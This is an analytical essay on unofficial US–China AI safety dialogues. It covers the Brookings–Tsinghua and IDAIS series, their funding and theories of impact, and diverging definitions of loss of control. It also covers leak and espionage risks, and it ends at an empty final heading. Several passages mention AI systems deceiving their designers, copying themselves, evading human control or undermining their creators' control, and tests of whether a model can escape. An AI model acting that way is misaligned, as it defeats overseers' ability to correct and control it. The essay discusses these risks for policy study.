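# Track II AI safety dialogues between the US and China: critiques and assessments

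## What the dialogues are and how their value can be judged

Track II AI safety dialogues between the United States and China are unofficial meetings at which experts from the two countries discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The participants are scholars, scientists, company staff and retired officials, who cannot commit their governments. The oldest series began in October 2019 and focused on military AI. Since then the agenda has widened to include AI-assisted cyberattacks, the use of AI to make pathogens, and the possibility that people lose control of an AI system. Organizers hope the talks make accidents and unwanted wars less likely. Sceptics say the talks change little or give a rival useful information.

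### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

Track I means official talks between governments, such as the meeting on AI that the two countries held in Geneva in May 2024, or the Super Intelligence Dialogue that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026. Track II means unofficial talks between people without a government mandate. In Track 1.5, serving officials also attend, but in a private capacity. At one such dialogue in Beijing in August 2026, representatives of Chinese government agencies and think tanks discussed AI and trade with a US group that included the Asia Society, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

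The labels Track II and Track 1.5 are a poor guide to how close a meeting is to government. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their donations, writes in *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* that experts on both sides generally expect to brief their officials afterwards, that government observers sometimes sit in on meetings labelled Track II, and that Chinese participants attend only with the Communist Party's permission. The charity therefore finds the term Track 1.5 of little use.

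Participants include former senior officials from both countries. According to *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully*, the Chinese delegation to an online session in February 2025 included a former ambassador to Washington, Cui Tiankai, and a former deputy secretary-general of China's cabinet. Colin Kahl, who leads the US team in the longest-running series, was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. These participants have no authority to negotiate, but they know which people in government to contact. One former US official who takes part in these talks described reporting back as a "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues.

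### The main series

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is the oldest. It is convened by the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Chris Meserole, who helped start it, explained why in a Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). In 2018 and 2019 there was much talk of an AI arms race in both capitals, trust was low, and the two governments barely communicated on the subject. He feared that each would misread the other's build-up. The founders chose a two-country format because they believed norms on nuclear weapons had first emerged between the superpowers and then spread.

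*Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) describes the first three meetings, held in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020, and online in October 2020, after the pandemic had stopped travel. Fu Ying is a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired general, was then president of Brookings. The fourteenth round took place in Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026, with more than 40 members of the two teams (CISS, 2026). Some accounts still give twelve rounds, including Yaqi Li's survey of the field in China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, but the count from CISS, the convener, is better.

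The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists more than security experts. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, convened the first meeting with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Li lists four later meetings, in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Canadians, Britons and others also attend, so IDAIS is a dialogue between China and the West rather than strictly between China and the US.

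Several smaller series run alongside these. INHR, a non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association have organized US–China talks on AI that included a session on biological risks. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank, held an online Track II with CISS in April 2025. Its two themes were US–China cooperation and competition in AI, and the spread of AI in developing countries (CISS, 2025). Some broader dialogues also cover AI. The eighth round of a Track II on the digital economy, held in Beijing in October 2025, covered AI, semiconductors and mobile networks.

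Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, keeps a database of Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries. Its *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found eight since 2022, only two of which dealt mainly with the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Most participants were foreign policy and military experts, with fewer scientists and people from industry. By comparison, the United States and China alone had more than 40 unofficial dialogues on all subjects. The number of AI dialogues had risen to twelve by September 2026, according to Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who cites Concordia AI's count. Both totals are for series, not single meetings, and neither is a count of US–China dialogues, because the category also includes talks between China and Europe, such as those that CISS holds with the Centre for Humanitarian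 Dialogue.

### How a meeting runs and who pays

A typical Brookings–Tsinghua round lasts two days and takes place in a third country. In the early rounds, the teams sent each other written memos beforehand. Meserole thought the most useful memos were those in which each side explained how it believed AI systems fail, because they countered the argument that caution was pointless since the other side did not understand the dangers.

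Next, Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, wrote hypothetical crises in which an AI-enabled weapon causes an accident. She deliberately made it impossible to tell which country was at fault. Later the experts played the scenarios in mixed teams. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices revealed what each side feared most.

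Much of the useful talk happens outside the formal sessions. Organizers and participants told Founders Pledge that Chinese experts often read out prepared statements in those sessions and speak more freely over dinner or at the bar. The charity concludes, unusually for a funder, that good hotels and business-class flights may help a dialogue work, and that the cheapest dialogue is not necessarily the best value.

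Privacy is the basic rule of these dialogues. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams published nothing about their talks at first, which Meserole credits with building trust. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) names seventeen people on the Chinese team, two of them retired senior colonels, but also mentions "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

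The dialogues produce several kinds of output. IDAIS scientists sign public statements, such as their 2024 list of red lines for AI development. Brookings and Tsinghua have published a glossary of AI terms. The digital economy group's recommendations to both governments appear in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). Funders tend to care most about private briefings for officials, which leave no public record.

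Private foundations pay for most of these dialogues. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, have funded the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Founders Pledge made or advised on grants of $100,000 to the Brookings series, $100,000 to a US–China dialogue run by Carnegie China, and €115,000 for the INHR session on AI and biology. It estimates that one session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000, so a grant of that size pays for about one session. At those prices, all fourteen Brookings–Tsinghua rounds would have cost between $1.4 million and $4.2 million, though the actual total was probably lower because some took place online.

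### From seven theories to one chain

Founders Pledge complains that public arguments for Track II are often "extremely fuzzy" and speak of trust and common ground without explaining how these alter what states do. Its report sets out seven ways in which a dialogue might work:

- Experts learn what the other side intends and can do, which may calm a spiral in which each country takes the other's defensive steps for threats.
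- They work out technical solutions that busy diplomats have neither the time nor the knowledge to find, a service the report calls a "diplomatic subsidy".
- They form a pool of people who understand both AI and the other country, and from which governments can later recruit.
- They prepare or support official talks, for instance by floating an idea to see how the other side reacts.
- They keep the conversation going when a new administration loses interest in it.
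- They bring a neglected danger to the attention of policymakers, including in China, where foreign donors can hardly fund advocacy directly.
- They give each side someone to contact in a crisis.

The charity considers the sixth the strongest but admits to only partly validating any of them. It also has an interest in the answer because it funds the kind of project it is assessing.

In most of these theories, participants learn something true, the information reaches an official, and it changes a decision. If someone from the talent pool becomes an official, what they learned reaches government more directly. A dialogue that outlasts a hostile administration lets participants keep learning until they can reach officials again. This sequence leaves out cases without government involvement, since a scientist or a company may also change course after a meeting.

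One story in the Founders Pledge report illustrates all three links and shows clearly what success would look like. In the summer of 2020, parts of the Chinese military believed that an American attack in the South China Sea was imminent. Chinese officials conveyed this through unofficial dialogues, the American participants passed it on, and Pentagon leaders called their counterparts to say that no attack was coming. The only source for the dialogues' role is an unnamed former US policymaker, and the episode did not concern AI.

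Some invented numbers show how the chain behaves. Suppose that one session has a 60 percent chance of teaching its participants something true and important. If it does, there is a 30 percent chance that the lesson reaches an official with a say in the matter. If it gets that far, there is a 5 percent chance that it changes a decision for the better when nothing else would have. The chance that the session achieves anything is then

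0.60 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.009,

or slightly under 1 percent.

The weak third link limits the result most. A flawless conversation, with the first figure at 100 percent, would raise the result only to 1.5 percent, while doubling the third figure to 10 percent would raise it to 1.8 percent. Even if the first two links were perfect, the result could not exceed the third link's 5 percent. An organizer with spare money might therefore do better to spend it on reaching decision-makers than on a better agenda.

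A session with such poor odds can still be worth funding. At $200,000, the middle of the Founders Pledge range, it breaks even if the improved decision is worth about $22 million (the cost divided by the 0.009 probability of improving it). A decision that made war between two nuclear powers even slightly less likely would be worth far more than that. But a small chance of harm can outweigh the benefit. If the better decision is worth $100 million, the session's expected benefit is $900,000. A 1 percent chance that a participant reveals information that does $100 million of damage is an expected loss of $1 million, which exceeds the benefit even before the cost of the session is counted.

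### Why outsiders can rarely see the links

Nobody knows the real values of these figures, and watching the dialogues reveals little about them. With the invented numbers above, and treating each round as independent, fourteen rounds would have about a 12 percent chance of improving at least one decision. Even a series that was well worth its money would therefore most likely have no results so far, which makes it hard to distinguish from a worthless one.

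Much of the rest is confidential. Publications offer some evidence on the first link, but the second is usually a private conversation, and officials have little reason to confirm the third. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, sees this as an advantage. He said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" about what comes out of a Track II and can pick up an idea or walk away from it. That freedom makes it easier to hold the talks, but it also makes it harder to trace their influence.

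There is also no second pair of AI superpowers that went without dialogues over the same years to serve as a comparison, and a government that adopts an idea experts had discussed may have reached it independently. Statistics from other fields help only a little. Founders Pledge cites work by the political scientist Tobias Böhmelt, who found that official mediation of conflicts was about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial talks accompanied it. The charity calls this weak evidence. Parties who badly want a settlement may open more channels, in which case the extra talks reflect good prospects rather than create them.

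The people best placed to judge the dialogues' value are mostly participants, organizers or funders, and this involvement can affect their judgment, as a small poll by Kimmel illustrates. He asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six people from Track II and AI safety work, to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks, while the Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The poll cannot settle which group is right, because it had only thirteen respondents, many of them Kimmel's own contacts. Years of fruitless negotiation may also have made the former officials too pessimistic.

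Insiders' testimony therefore carries most weight when it goes against their interest. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, said in the 2025 webinar that the dialogue had achieved its original objectives, as a convener would be expected to say. She also called its progress limited, which is stronger evidence. So is the remark by Ryan Hass of Brookings, after seven years of these meetings, that some of them felt as if they had made no progress at all.

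## Whether the talks build a shared understanding of AI risk

Participants in a dialogue can inform their governments only if they have learned something true, and rivals have reasons to mislead each other. A Chinese delegate who says that China takes the danger of AI-designed pathogens seriously may be sincere, misinformed or repeating an official line, and the American delegates cannot inspect Chinese laboratories to find out.

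Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, offers the best answer to this problem in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He accepts that the two powers do not trust each other and thinks they don't need to. In his view, talks build confidence in the other side's understanding of the risks, not in its intentions. A side that has not done the work can easily claim to take a risk seriously, but it will find it much harder to explain how it tests for that risk and what it did when a model failed the test. Sheehan writes that during a dialogue it often becomes "abundantly clear" whether the other side has thought hard about a danger. That does not guarantee action, but combined with a sober view of the other side's interests, it helps predict what that side might do. Without this information, leaders in each capital will assume that the other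 is racing ahead with no safeguards.

Sheehan is mainly discussing official talks and leaves the less sensitive subjects to Track II. His argument needs an extra step when the participants are not officials, because a scientist may understand a danger that the military or the party leadership ignores. What these participants understand is therefore weaker evidence of what the state understands.

### Two glossaries instead of one

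The Brookings–Tsinghua teams found early on that they lacked common definitions, so they produced a pair of glossaries in which each team explains what it means by the same terms. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) appeared nearly five years after the first meeting. In Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 more terms related to AI risk, and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added nine terms that March and one more in January 2026. None of the American definitions is official, although the team borrowed from government publications where it could.

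The American and Chinese entries on "loss of control" have a similar core meaning, but the Chinese entry is broader. The American team means a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because it deceives them, copies itself or pursues goals its makers did not intend. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition in Chinese and had to build one. It defines loss of control as a situation in which the system does not operate according to human objectives, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. But it also includes extremists using AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons. Americans would usually call that misuse, since the system may be doing exactly what its user wants.

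If the two governments promised to work together against loss of control, American officials might expect joint research on AI systems that resist being switched off. Chinese officials could keep the promise, as they understood it, by limiting what chatbots reveal about nerve agents.

The gap is wider on autonomous weapons. The American definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input, even if an operator can override it. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) instead follows a Chinese government paper that divides such weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon must have at least five features:

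- It is lethal.
- It operates without human intervention throughout its mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it is activated.
- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns and extends its functions beyond what people can predict.

A weapon with a working off switch therefore does not count as an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon. China could support a ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons and give up very little. An American negotiator who had read only the phrase "ban on autonomous weapons" would miss this.

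Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, encountered the same difference in another Track II dialogue. He recalls in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* that the two sides were "talking past each other" about these weapons until both wrote down their definitions.

### An argument about acceptable accidents

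DefenseScoop does not name the organizer of Shanahan's series, but its members and agenda suggest the talks run by INHR. In one exercise, a fictional country's weapon killed another country's pilot because of a faulty algorithm. The participants soon realized that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the weapon's owner could show how carefully it had tested the weapon. An unnamed former senior US official called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had preferred to discuss broad principles. The group went on to draft guidelines for testing weapons and investigating accidents. This account of what the Chinese learned comes only from an American, but the change of agenda supports it.

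The same official described a less comfortable session, on acceptable error rates. A Chinese participant said a "75% safety level" was needed. The Americans asked whether he could really accept a 25 percent risk of an accident. He replied by asking what harm that would do: "One dead American?"

The official thought he might have been joking, and no Chinese version of the exchange is public, so it is too weak a basis for inferring what error rate the Chinese military tolerates. But it does show why a general agreement that weapons should be safe achieves little. Two delegations can sign one and still disagree about how often a weapon may fail and whose deaths count against it.

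### What the scientists have signed

IDAIS seeks a common text instead of parallel definitions. At its Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under its five red lines, no AI system should:

- be capable of copying or upgrading itself unless people have explicitly agreed to this and take part in it;
- act to increase its power and influence unduly;
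- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

The signatories also wanted governments to register the most powerful models and training runs, and developers to prove that their systems would not cross the red lines. They asked developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

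This is more specific than most diplomatic language, but "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" leave it unclear where each line is. The signatories acknowledged this by calling for methods to turn the lines into tests.

Participants at the July 2025 Shanghai meeting again called for red lines, this time ones that outsiders could verify, and for research into AI that is safe by design. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), earlier statements had placed the danger largely in the future, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some current systems already show a tendency to undermine their creators' control. Concordia AI's chief executive signed the statement, so its account is not neutral. At the 2026 London meeting, the scientists turned to cyberattacks and biological misuse. They predicted that groups with little technical skill would gain some state-level hacking capabilities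 within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

The meetings may not have brought participants closer together, because the organizers may have invited people who already agreed. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who attended in Beijing, told Silicon UK that there was "remarkable agreement" on the red lines, which is consistent with that explanation. A signed statement records only the participants' final views, so showing that they changed their minds would also require evidence of what they thought beforehand.

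The statements can inform outsiders even if they persuaded nobody. An American official who doubted that any senior Chinese figure feared losing control of AI can now see that Andrew Yao and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying signed the Shanghai text. But their signatures don't show how many of their colleagues share that fear.

### What public documents already show

Documents written for a domestic audience are a better guide to how widely a view is held. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, excluding international declarations. The documents were government policies, company white papers and technical papers released with new models, most of them from 2023 or later. The researchers read them in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or form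 of governance they concerned. Two authors then rated each overlap independently and settled their differences by discussion, but they did not calculate a formal measure of how often their ratings agreed.

| Overlap | Risks | Forms of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
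| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot projects |

The two countries agreed most on ordinary product safety and only moderately on the dangers that fill the dialogues' agendas. A Chinese safety benchmark listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography, while President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much a model would add to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet. AI that copies itself or evades human control also came up far more often in American documents than in Chinese ones.

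The comparison is dated because it relies heavily on the Biden order, which President Trump has since rescinded, and the researchers collected their documents in April 2024. The first author, Saad Siddiqui, works at the Safe AI Forum, which organizes IDAIS, and the paper recommends a topic for IDAIS to take up. He therefore had a motive to find promising common ground, but the team did not rate the overlap on dangerous capabilities as strong.

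The study identified these overlaps from documents alone, so organizers have to justify a meeting by what it could add, such as an explanation of how a testing rule works in practice or why a drafting committee dropped a clause. For example, Siddiqui and colleagues report that a draft Chinese standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons and a later draft did not.

### The nuclear precedent

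The closest precedent with a published evaluation is a Track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear weapons that ran from 2004 to 2019. Santoro and Gromoll reviewed it in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (2020), using its written reports and their own experience. Both had taken part in many rounds, and Santoro had helped organize them. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which paid for almost the entire dialogue, also sponsored the review.

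The talks took three to five years to become candid. The Chinese participants at first brought stilted talking points, but later said, often in side conversations, that Beijing was reviewing or fiercely debating a policy. From the late 2000s they also disagreed with one another in front of the Americans, who could then see which positions had support. Officers from China's nuclear missile force stayed away at first, then after some years sat silently along the wall, and eventually took seats at the table and presented papers.

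Participants took four to five years to agree on basic terms. The Chinese participants associated "deterrence" with blackmail and looked alarmed when an American spoke of strengthening it. The Americans used "strategic stability" to mean a balance in which neither side sees a gain in using nuclear weapons or racing to build more. The Chinese wondered whether it meant preserving the status quo and holding back China's rise.

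The Americans shared more information than they received, but most of it was already public in the United States, while China publishes almost nothing about its nuclear forces. Santoro and Gromoll therefore judge that China gained more information and that the United States gained more significant information. They report that the Pacific Forum, the institute that ran the dialogue for most of its life, considered the exchange a "win-win". An assessment from outside the institute would carry more weight, but the reasoning is sound, because a fact that is hard to obtain can be worth more than many that are already public.

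The US side suspended the dialogue in 2019. China had refused for years to move to official talks and had not managed to host the Beijing rounds of 2018 and 2019. The Chinese delegations to the latest sessions in Hawaii had also become markedly less senior.

Santoro and Gromoll call the outcome a mixed success. They conclude that the two sides understood each other much better than in 2004, but also that mutual understanding and optimism seemed to decline from the early 2010s. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the participants came to see each other's aims more clearly and liked them less. If so, the case supports Sheehan's claim that understanding can grow without trust, and weakens the hope that understanding alone will ease a rivalry.

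The Brookings–Tsinghua teams took about as long to publish their first definitions as the nuclear experts took to agree on theirs. But nuclear deterrence was already an old subject in 2004, whereas AI changes between meetings. CISS dated its entry on loss of control December 2025, 21 months after the scientists in Beijing had warned of that danger. At this pace, a dialogue risks defining the problems of the previous generation of models.

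### One word for safety and security

Translation makes the problem worse. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies). In official use, security includes protection from threats to Communist Party rule. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, argues that this ambiguity has led Western researchers, including Sheehan, to see more convergence than there is.

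Colville's main evidence is a set of standards that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025. The standards list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must test their models with at least 2,000 questions, which they must update monthly. According to a related set of sample questions, a model should recognize that advocacy of human rights can threaten state power. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to the standards. When Colville asked three Chinese chatbots about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, two gave only a statement praising the government's work.

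On this evidence, a Chinese promise of "AI safety" may include censorship, but it could still cover protection against rogue systems or biological weapons. Colville agrees that some of the 31 risks match international standards and that scientists are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks. In that dialogue, participants can avoid the word "safety" and ask whether a developer tests for a specific capability, such as helping someone make a pathogen.

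Chinese experts are also suspicious of American vocabulary. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) of CISS argues that US terms such as "frontier threshold" also serve as industrial policy, because they protect certain firms and make export controls look legitimate. Dong would rather have outside tests and tamper-proof records than wait for trust. Such checks would show what a developer does, which dialogue cannot establish.

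In July 2026 Xi Jinping made his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but it is unclear what he meant. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls the remark new, though she doubts that it shows concern about misaligned AI, since "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. American participants could usefully and informally ask their Chinese counterparts what Xi meant, although the counterparts may not know either.

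### Who is in the room

Sheehan's method works only with people who would know the answers. If a retired ambassador cannot describe how Chinese companies test for dangerous capabilities, that reveals little about the companies. Concordia AI's survey found that diplomats and soldiers have dominated these meetings. Xu and Sun (2024) argue in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* that too few scientists and company experts take part, so discussion drifts towards geopolitics and away from problems the two sides could solve together, such as how to test a model. Their criticism carries more weight because Sun Chenghao works at CISS, which convenes several of the dialogues.

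IDAIS partly meets this criticism. The Shanghai signatories included a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun, researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises Elon Musk's company xAI. But while scientists can explain how a model deceives its testers, few know how a military would respond if an AI-guided weapon hit the wrong ship. The nuclear dialogue gave the Americans valuable insight into Chinese missile strategy once officers from the missile force began to speak. For AI, the nearest equivalents would be the staff who run safety tests at the leading developers and the officers who decide when a weapon is ready for use.

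## Security risks and the use of the dialogues by states

The people who test models at the leading developers also know a lot that a rival would like to learn. In *Topics for track IIs*, a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, Guest and Williams (2024) distinguish two ways that conversations about safety can leak sensitive information. Proliferation is the spread of knowledge of how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) capabilities. Unintended capabilities disclosure happens when a participant reveals, against their government's wishes, how capable their country's systems are.

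Sharing safety methods can reveal how to build more capable models, because many of these methods also make a model more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. This makes the model easier to steer, which helps in developing military software as well as in getting polite answers.

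Tests for dangerous capabilities raise a similar problem. To find out whether a model can help design a pathogen, testers have to draw the ability out, for instance with better prompts or extra training. Otherwise, a poor result might only reflect weak testing rather than a lack of ability. A full description of the test is therefore partly a guide to making a model better at the dangerous task. Guest and Williams add that a country may prefer its rival to remain unsure of what the rival's own models can do, since that uncertainty makes it harder for the rival to plan an attack.

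They worry less about tests of whether a model can escape human control, for example by copying itself to an outside server, because a state would find it hard to use that ability against another country. But tests of how well a model acts on its own can still help people build better AI agents.

Participants can disclose sensitive information indirectly. If an American mentions that a company has started testing for some danger, Chinese listeners may conclude that its newest models are close to posing it. A rival that learns of a weakness can target it, and one that is sure of its opponent's strength may act more boldly. It is less clear whether disclosure also speeds up an AI race. Guest and Williams cite two mathematical models of such races. In the older one, more disclosure makes a race more dangerous, while in the newer one it does so only where a small lead greatly improves the chance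 of winning.

### Sorting an agenda

Guest and Williams grade topics by risk and do not ban any outright. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, sets firmer limits. Neither side, he writes, should explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialist knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology. Scott Singer works at the Carnegie Endowment and convenes Track II talks himself, though these limits were meant for official ones. Applied to an imaginary two-day meeting, the two sets of advice suggest roughly this division:

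| Topic | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a country needs one AI regulator or several | Safe | Laws and institutions are public |
| Published research on models that deceive people | Safe | Both sides can already read it |
| How to organize a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave | Safe | Participants can leave out the prompts |
| Which dangers regulators should tackle first | Borderline | The answer may hint at what unreleased models can do |
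| How to test whether a model can evade human control | Borderline | The methods may help in building AI agents |
| A training method that makes models both safer and more useful | Borderline | The rival gains on both counts |
| Technical details of tests for help with biological weapons | Excluded | Testers have to bring out the ability they are looking for |
| Prompts that extract sensitive data | Excluded | Others could use them on the same models |
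| How a developer guards its model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned | Excluded | A thief could use the details |

Experts disagree about sharing biological tests. Sheehan thinks methods for testing whether a model can discover new pathogens are among the most valuable things the two countries could share. If the technical details prove too risky, he would have them discuss general approaches to testing instead, which Guest and Williams would also allow.

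For methods that help on both counts, Sheehan offers a rule of thumb. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. Whether he is right depends on which danger is greater. Let A be the harm that the United States expects from accidents with Chinese AI, and M the harm it expects from China's hostile use of AI. Suppose that the technique cuts A by 25 percent and raises M by 2 percent. Sharing it then pays if

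0.25 × A > 0.02 × M,

or in other words if M is less than 12.5 times A. An official who thinks hostile use is twice as worrying as accidents should share the technique, and one who thinks it fifty times as worrying should not. The sum also assumes that harm rises in step with capability. A gain of 2 percent could do far more damage if it took a model from almost designing a working pathogen to actually doing so. In practice, nobody can measure safety or capability this finely.

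Guest and Williams do not say how to weigh the risk of a leak against the benefit of preventing an accident. They also consider only the topics on the agenda, though participants often talk most freely over dinner. A retired official may not know which details a company considers secret. For this reason, Singer wants the US government to consult the leading developers before official talks. The organizer of a Track II dialogue would have to arrange such a consultation privately.

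American participants have less to leak in areas where China has caught up. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has built its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's.

### Spies at the table

Organizers told Founders Pledge that both sides expect intelligence collection at these meetings. One person the charity interviewed described some dialogues as "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other bodies. A former US official in the talks on AI and biology assumed that someone at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans. The official did not mind, because the Americans wanted their information to reach Beijing and an intelligence report would get it there faster.

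An intelligence collector at a dialogue can be useful when the Americans want to deliver a message, such as a reassurance about their intentions, but will also report an engineer's careless remark. Founders Pledge therefore advises organizers to warn participants beforehand, put some topics off limits and keep governments informed. It also recommends debriefing participants afterwards, because a rival can use the talks to plant false information. An exaggerated claim about a secret military system, for example, could intensify the race that the talks are meant to ease.

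Similar accounts come from older exchanges. The Hoover Institution's *Think Tanks* (2019) draws on interviews conducted in 2018, before the AI dialogues began, with 17 analysts at 11 American think tanks. It reports that some Chinese visitors arrived with barely disguised "shopping lists" of questions, especially before summits. A Chinese scholar told one analyst that every meeting with an American expert led to a written report.

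That is good evidence that information is being collected, but not that the collection has done damage. Neither Guest and Williams nor Founders Pledge names a case in which a sensitive capability leaked through an AI dialogue. This is only mildly reassuring, because the victim of such a leak might never notice it and would have little reason to publicize it. The Americans also learn from dialogues. In the nuclear dialogue, China said less than the US did but revealed things it had not published.

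### How close the Chinese side is to the state

Another worry is co-optation, in which a state uses a seemingly independent dialogue for its own ends. The dialogue could serve as propaganda even if participants revealed no secrets.

The Chinese side's ties to the state are well documented. In February 2025, several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) lists among the association's members the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. One of these research bodies also does work for the military industry and has taken part in Track II talks on the digital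 economy. Fu Ying and Andrew Yao, prominent figures from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and IDAIS, both helped to build the association, which represents China abroad.

Singer and colleagues think that Beijing backed the association mainly to gain a part in international discussions of AI. When they wrote, it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese name reverses the order. These details fit their reading, but the motive remains an inference, and the association's exact relationship to the government is unclear. They also believe that its leading experts are sincere, which is compatible with the government having its own reasons to sponsor them. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that people would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI far more powerful than themselves.

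Critics of exchanges with China often point to the united front, the Communist Party's system for winning over people outside the party, at home and abroad. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Party's One-Way Approach to People-to-People Exchanges* (2025), the party manages all such exchanges through this system. The paper cites Chinese universities that screened participants for "political literacy", and a 2017 training session on foreign policy and ideological discipline for a group about to visit an American university. It also examines a foundation that calls itself independent but lists at least 17 donors who have sat on the party-led body that advises the government.

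None of these examples concerns AI, so applying them to the AI dialogues is an inference. The Hoover interviews are more relevant because they cover Track II talks. By 2018, Chinese institutions needed central government approval for topics and foreign guests before hosting a meeting. In front of colleagues, Chinese participants were afraid to say anything that might cause trouble at home. One American had moved away from Track II because the Chinese had little to offer "beyond the Xi catechism".

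The best-documented abuse of unofficial contacts was by the Soviet Union. Founders Pledge notes that the KGB and the East German Stasi funded Western peace movements and placed agents in them. A Reagan administration official suspected that the organizers of the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists met, were an "unwitting tool of the Kremlin".

But Pugwash also supports the main reply to these critics, which is that participants close to the state can reach its leaders. Its Soviet participants could do so, and historians credit the conferences with influencing Soviet arms control policy. A Chinese scientist with no party connections might speak more freely but would have no access to anyone powerful. Founders Pledge warns that lessons from the Soviet Union may not hold for China. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) also expect Chinese participants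 to have closer ties to their government than Americans do. They would still invite the Chinese participants and have the others consider those ties when interpreting what they say.

The second reply is that a dialogue can be informative even when nobody is candid. Founders Pledge suggests watching whom Beijing sends, who defers to whom, and whether the other delegates respect or ignore a scientist who worries about safety. Even a prepared statement is useful if it differs from the previous year's. But these clues are easy to misread, and a delegation that knows the Americans are watching can stage some of them.

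### Delay, image and "chips for safety"

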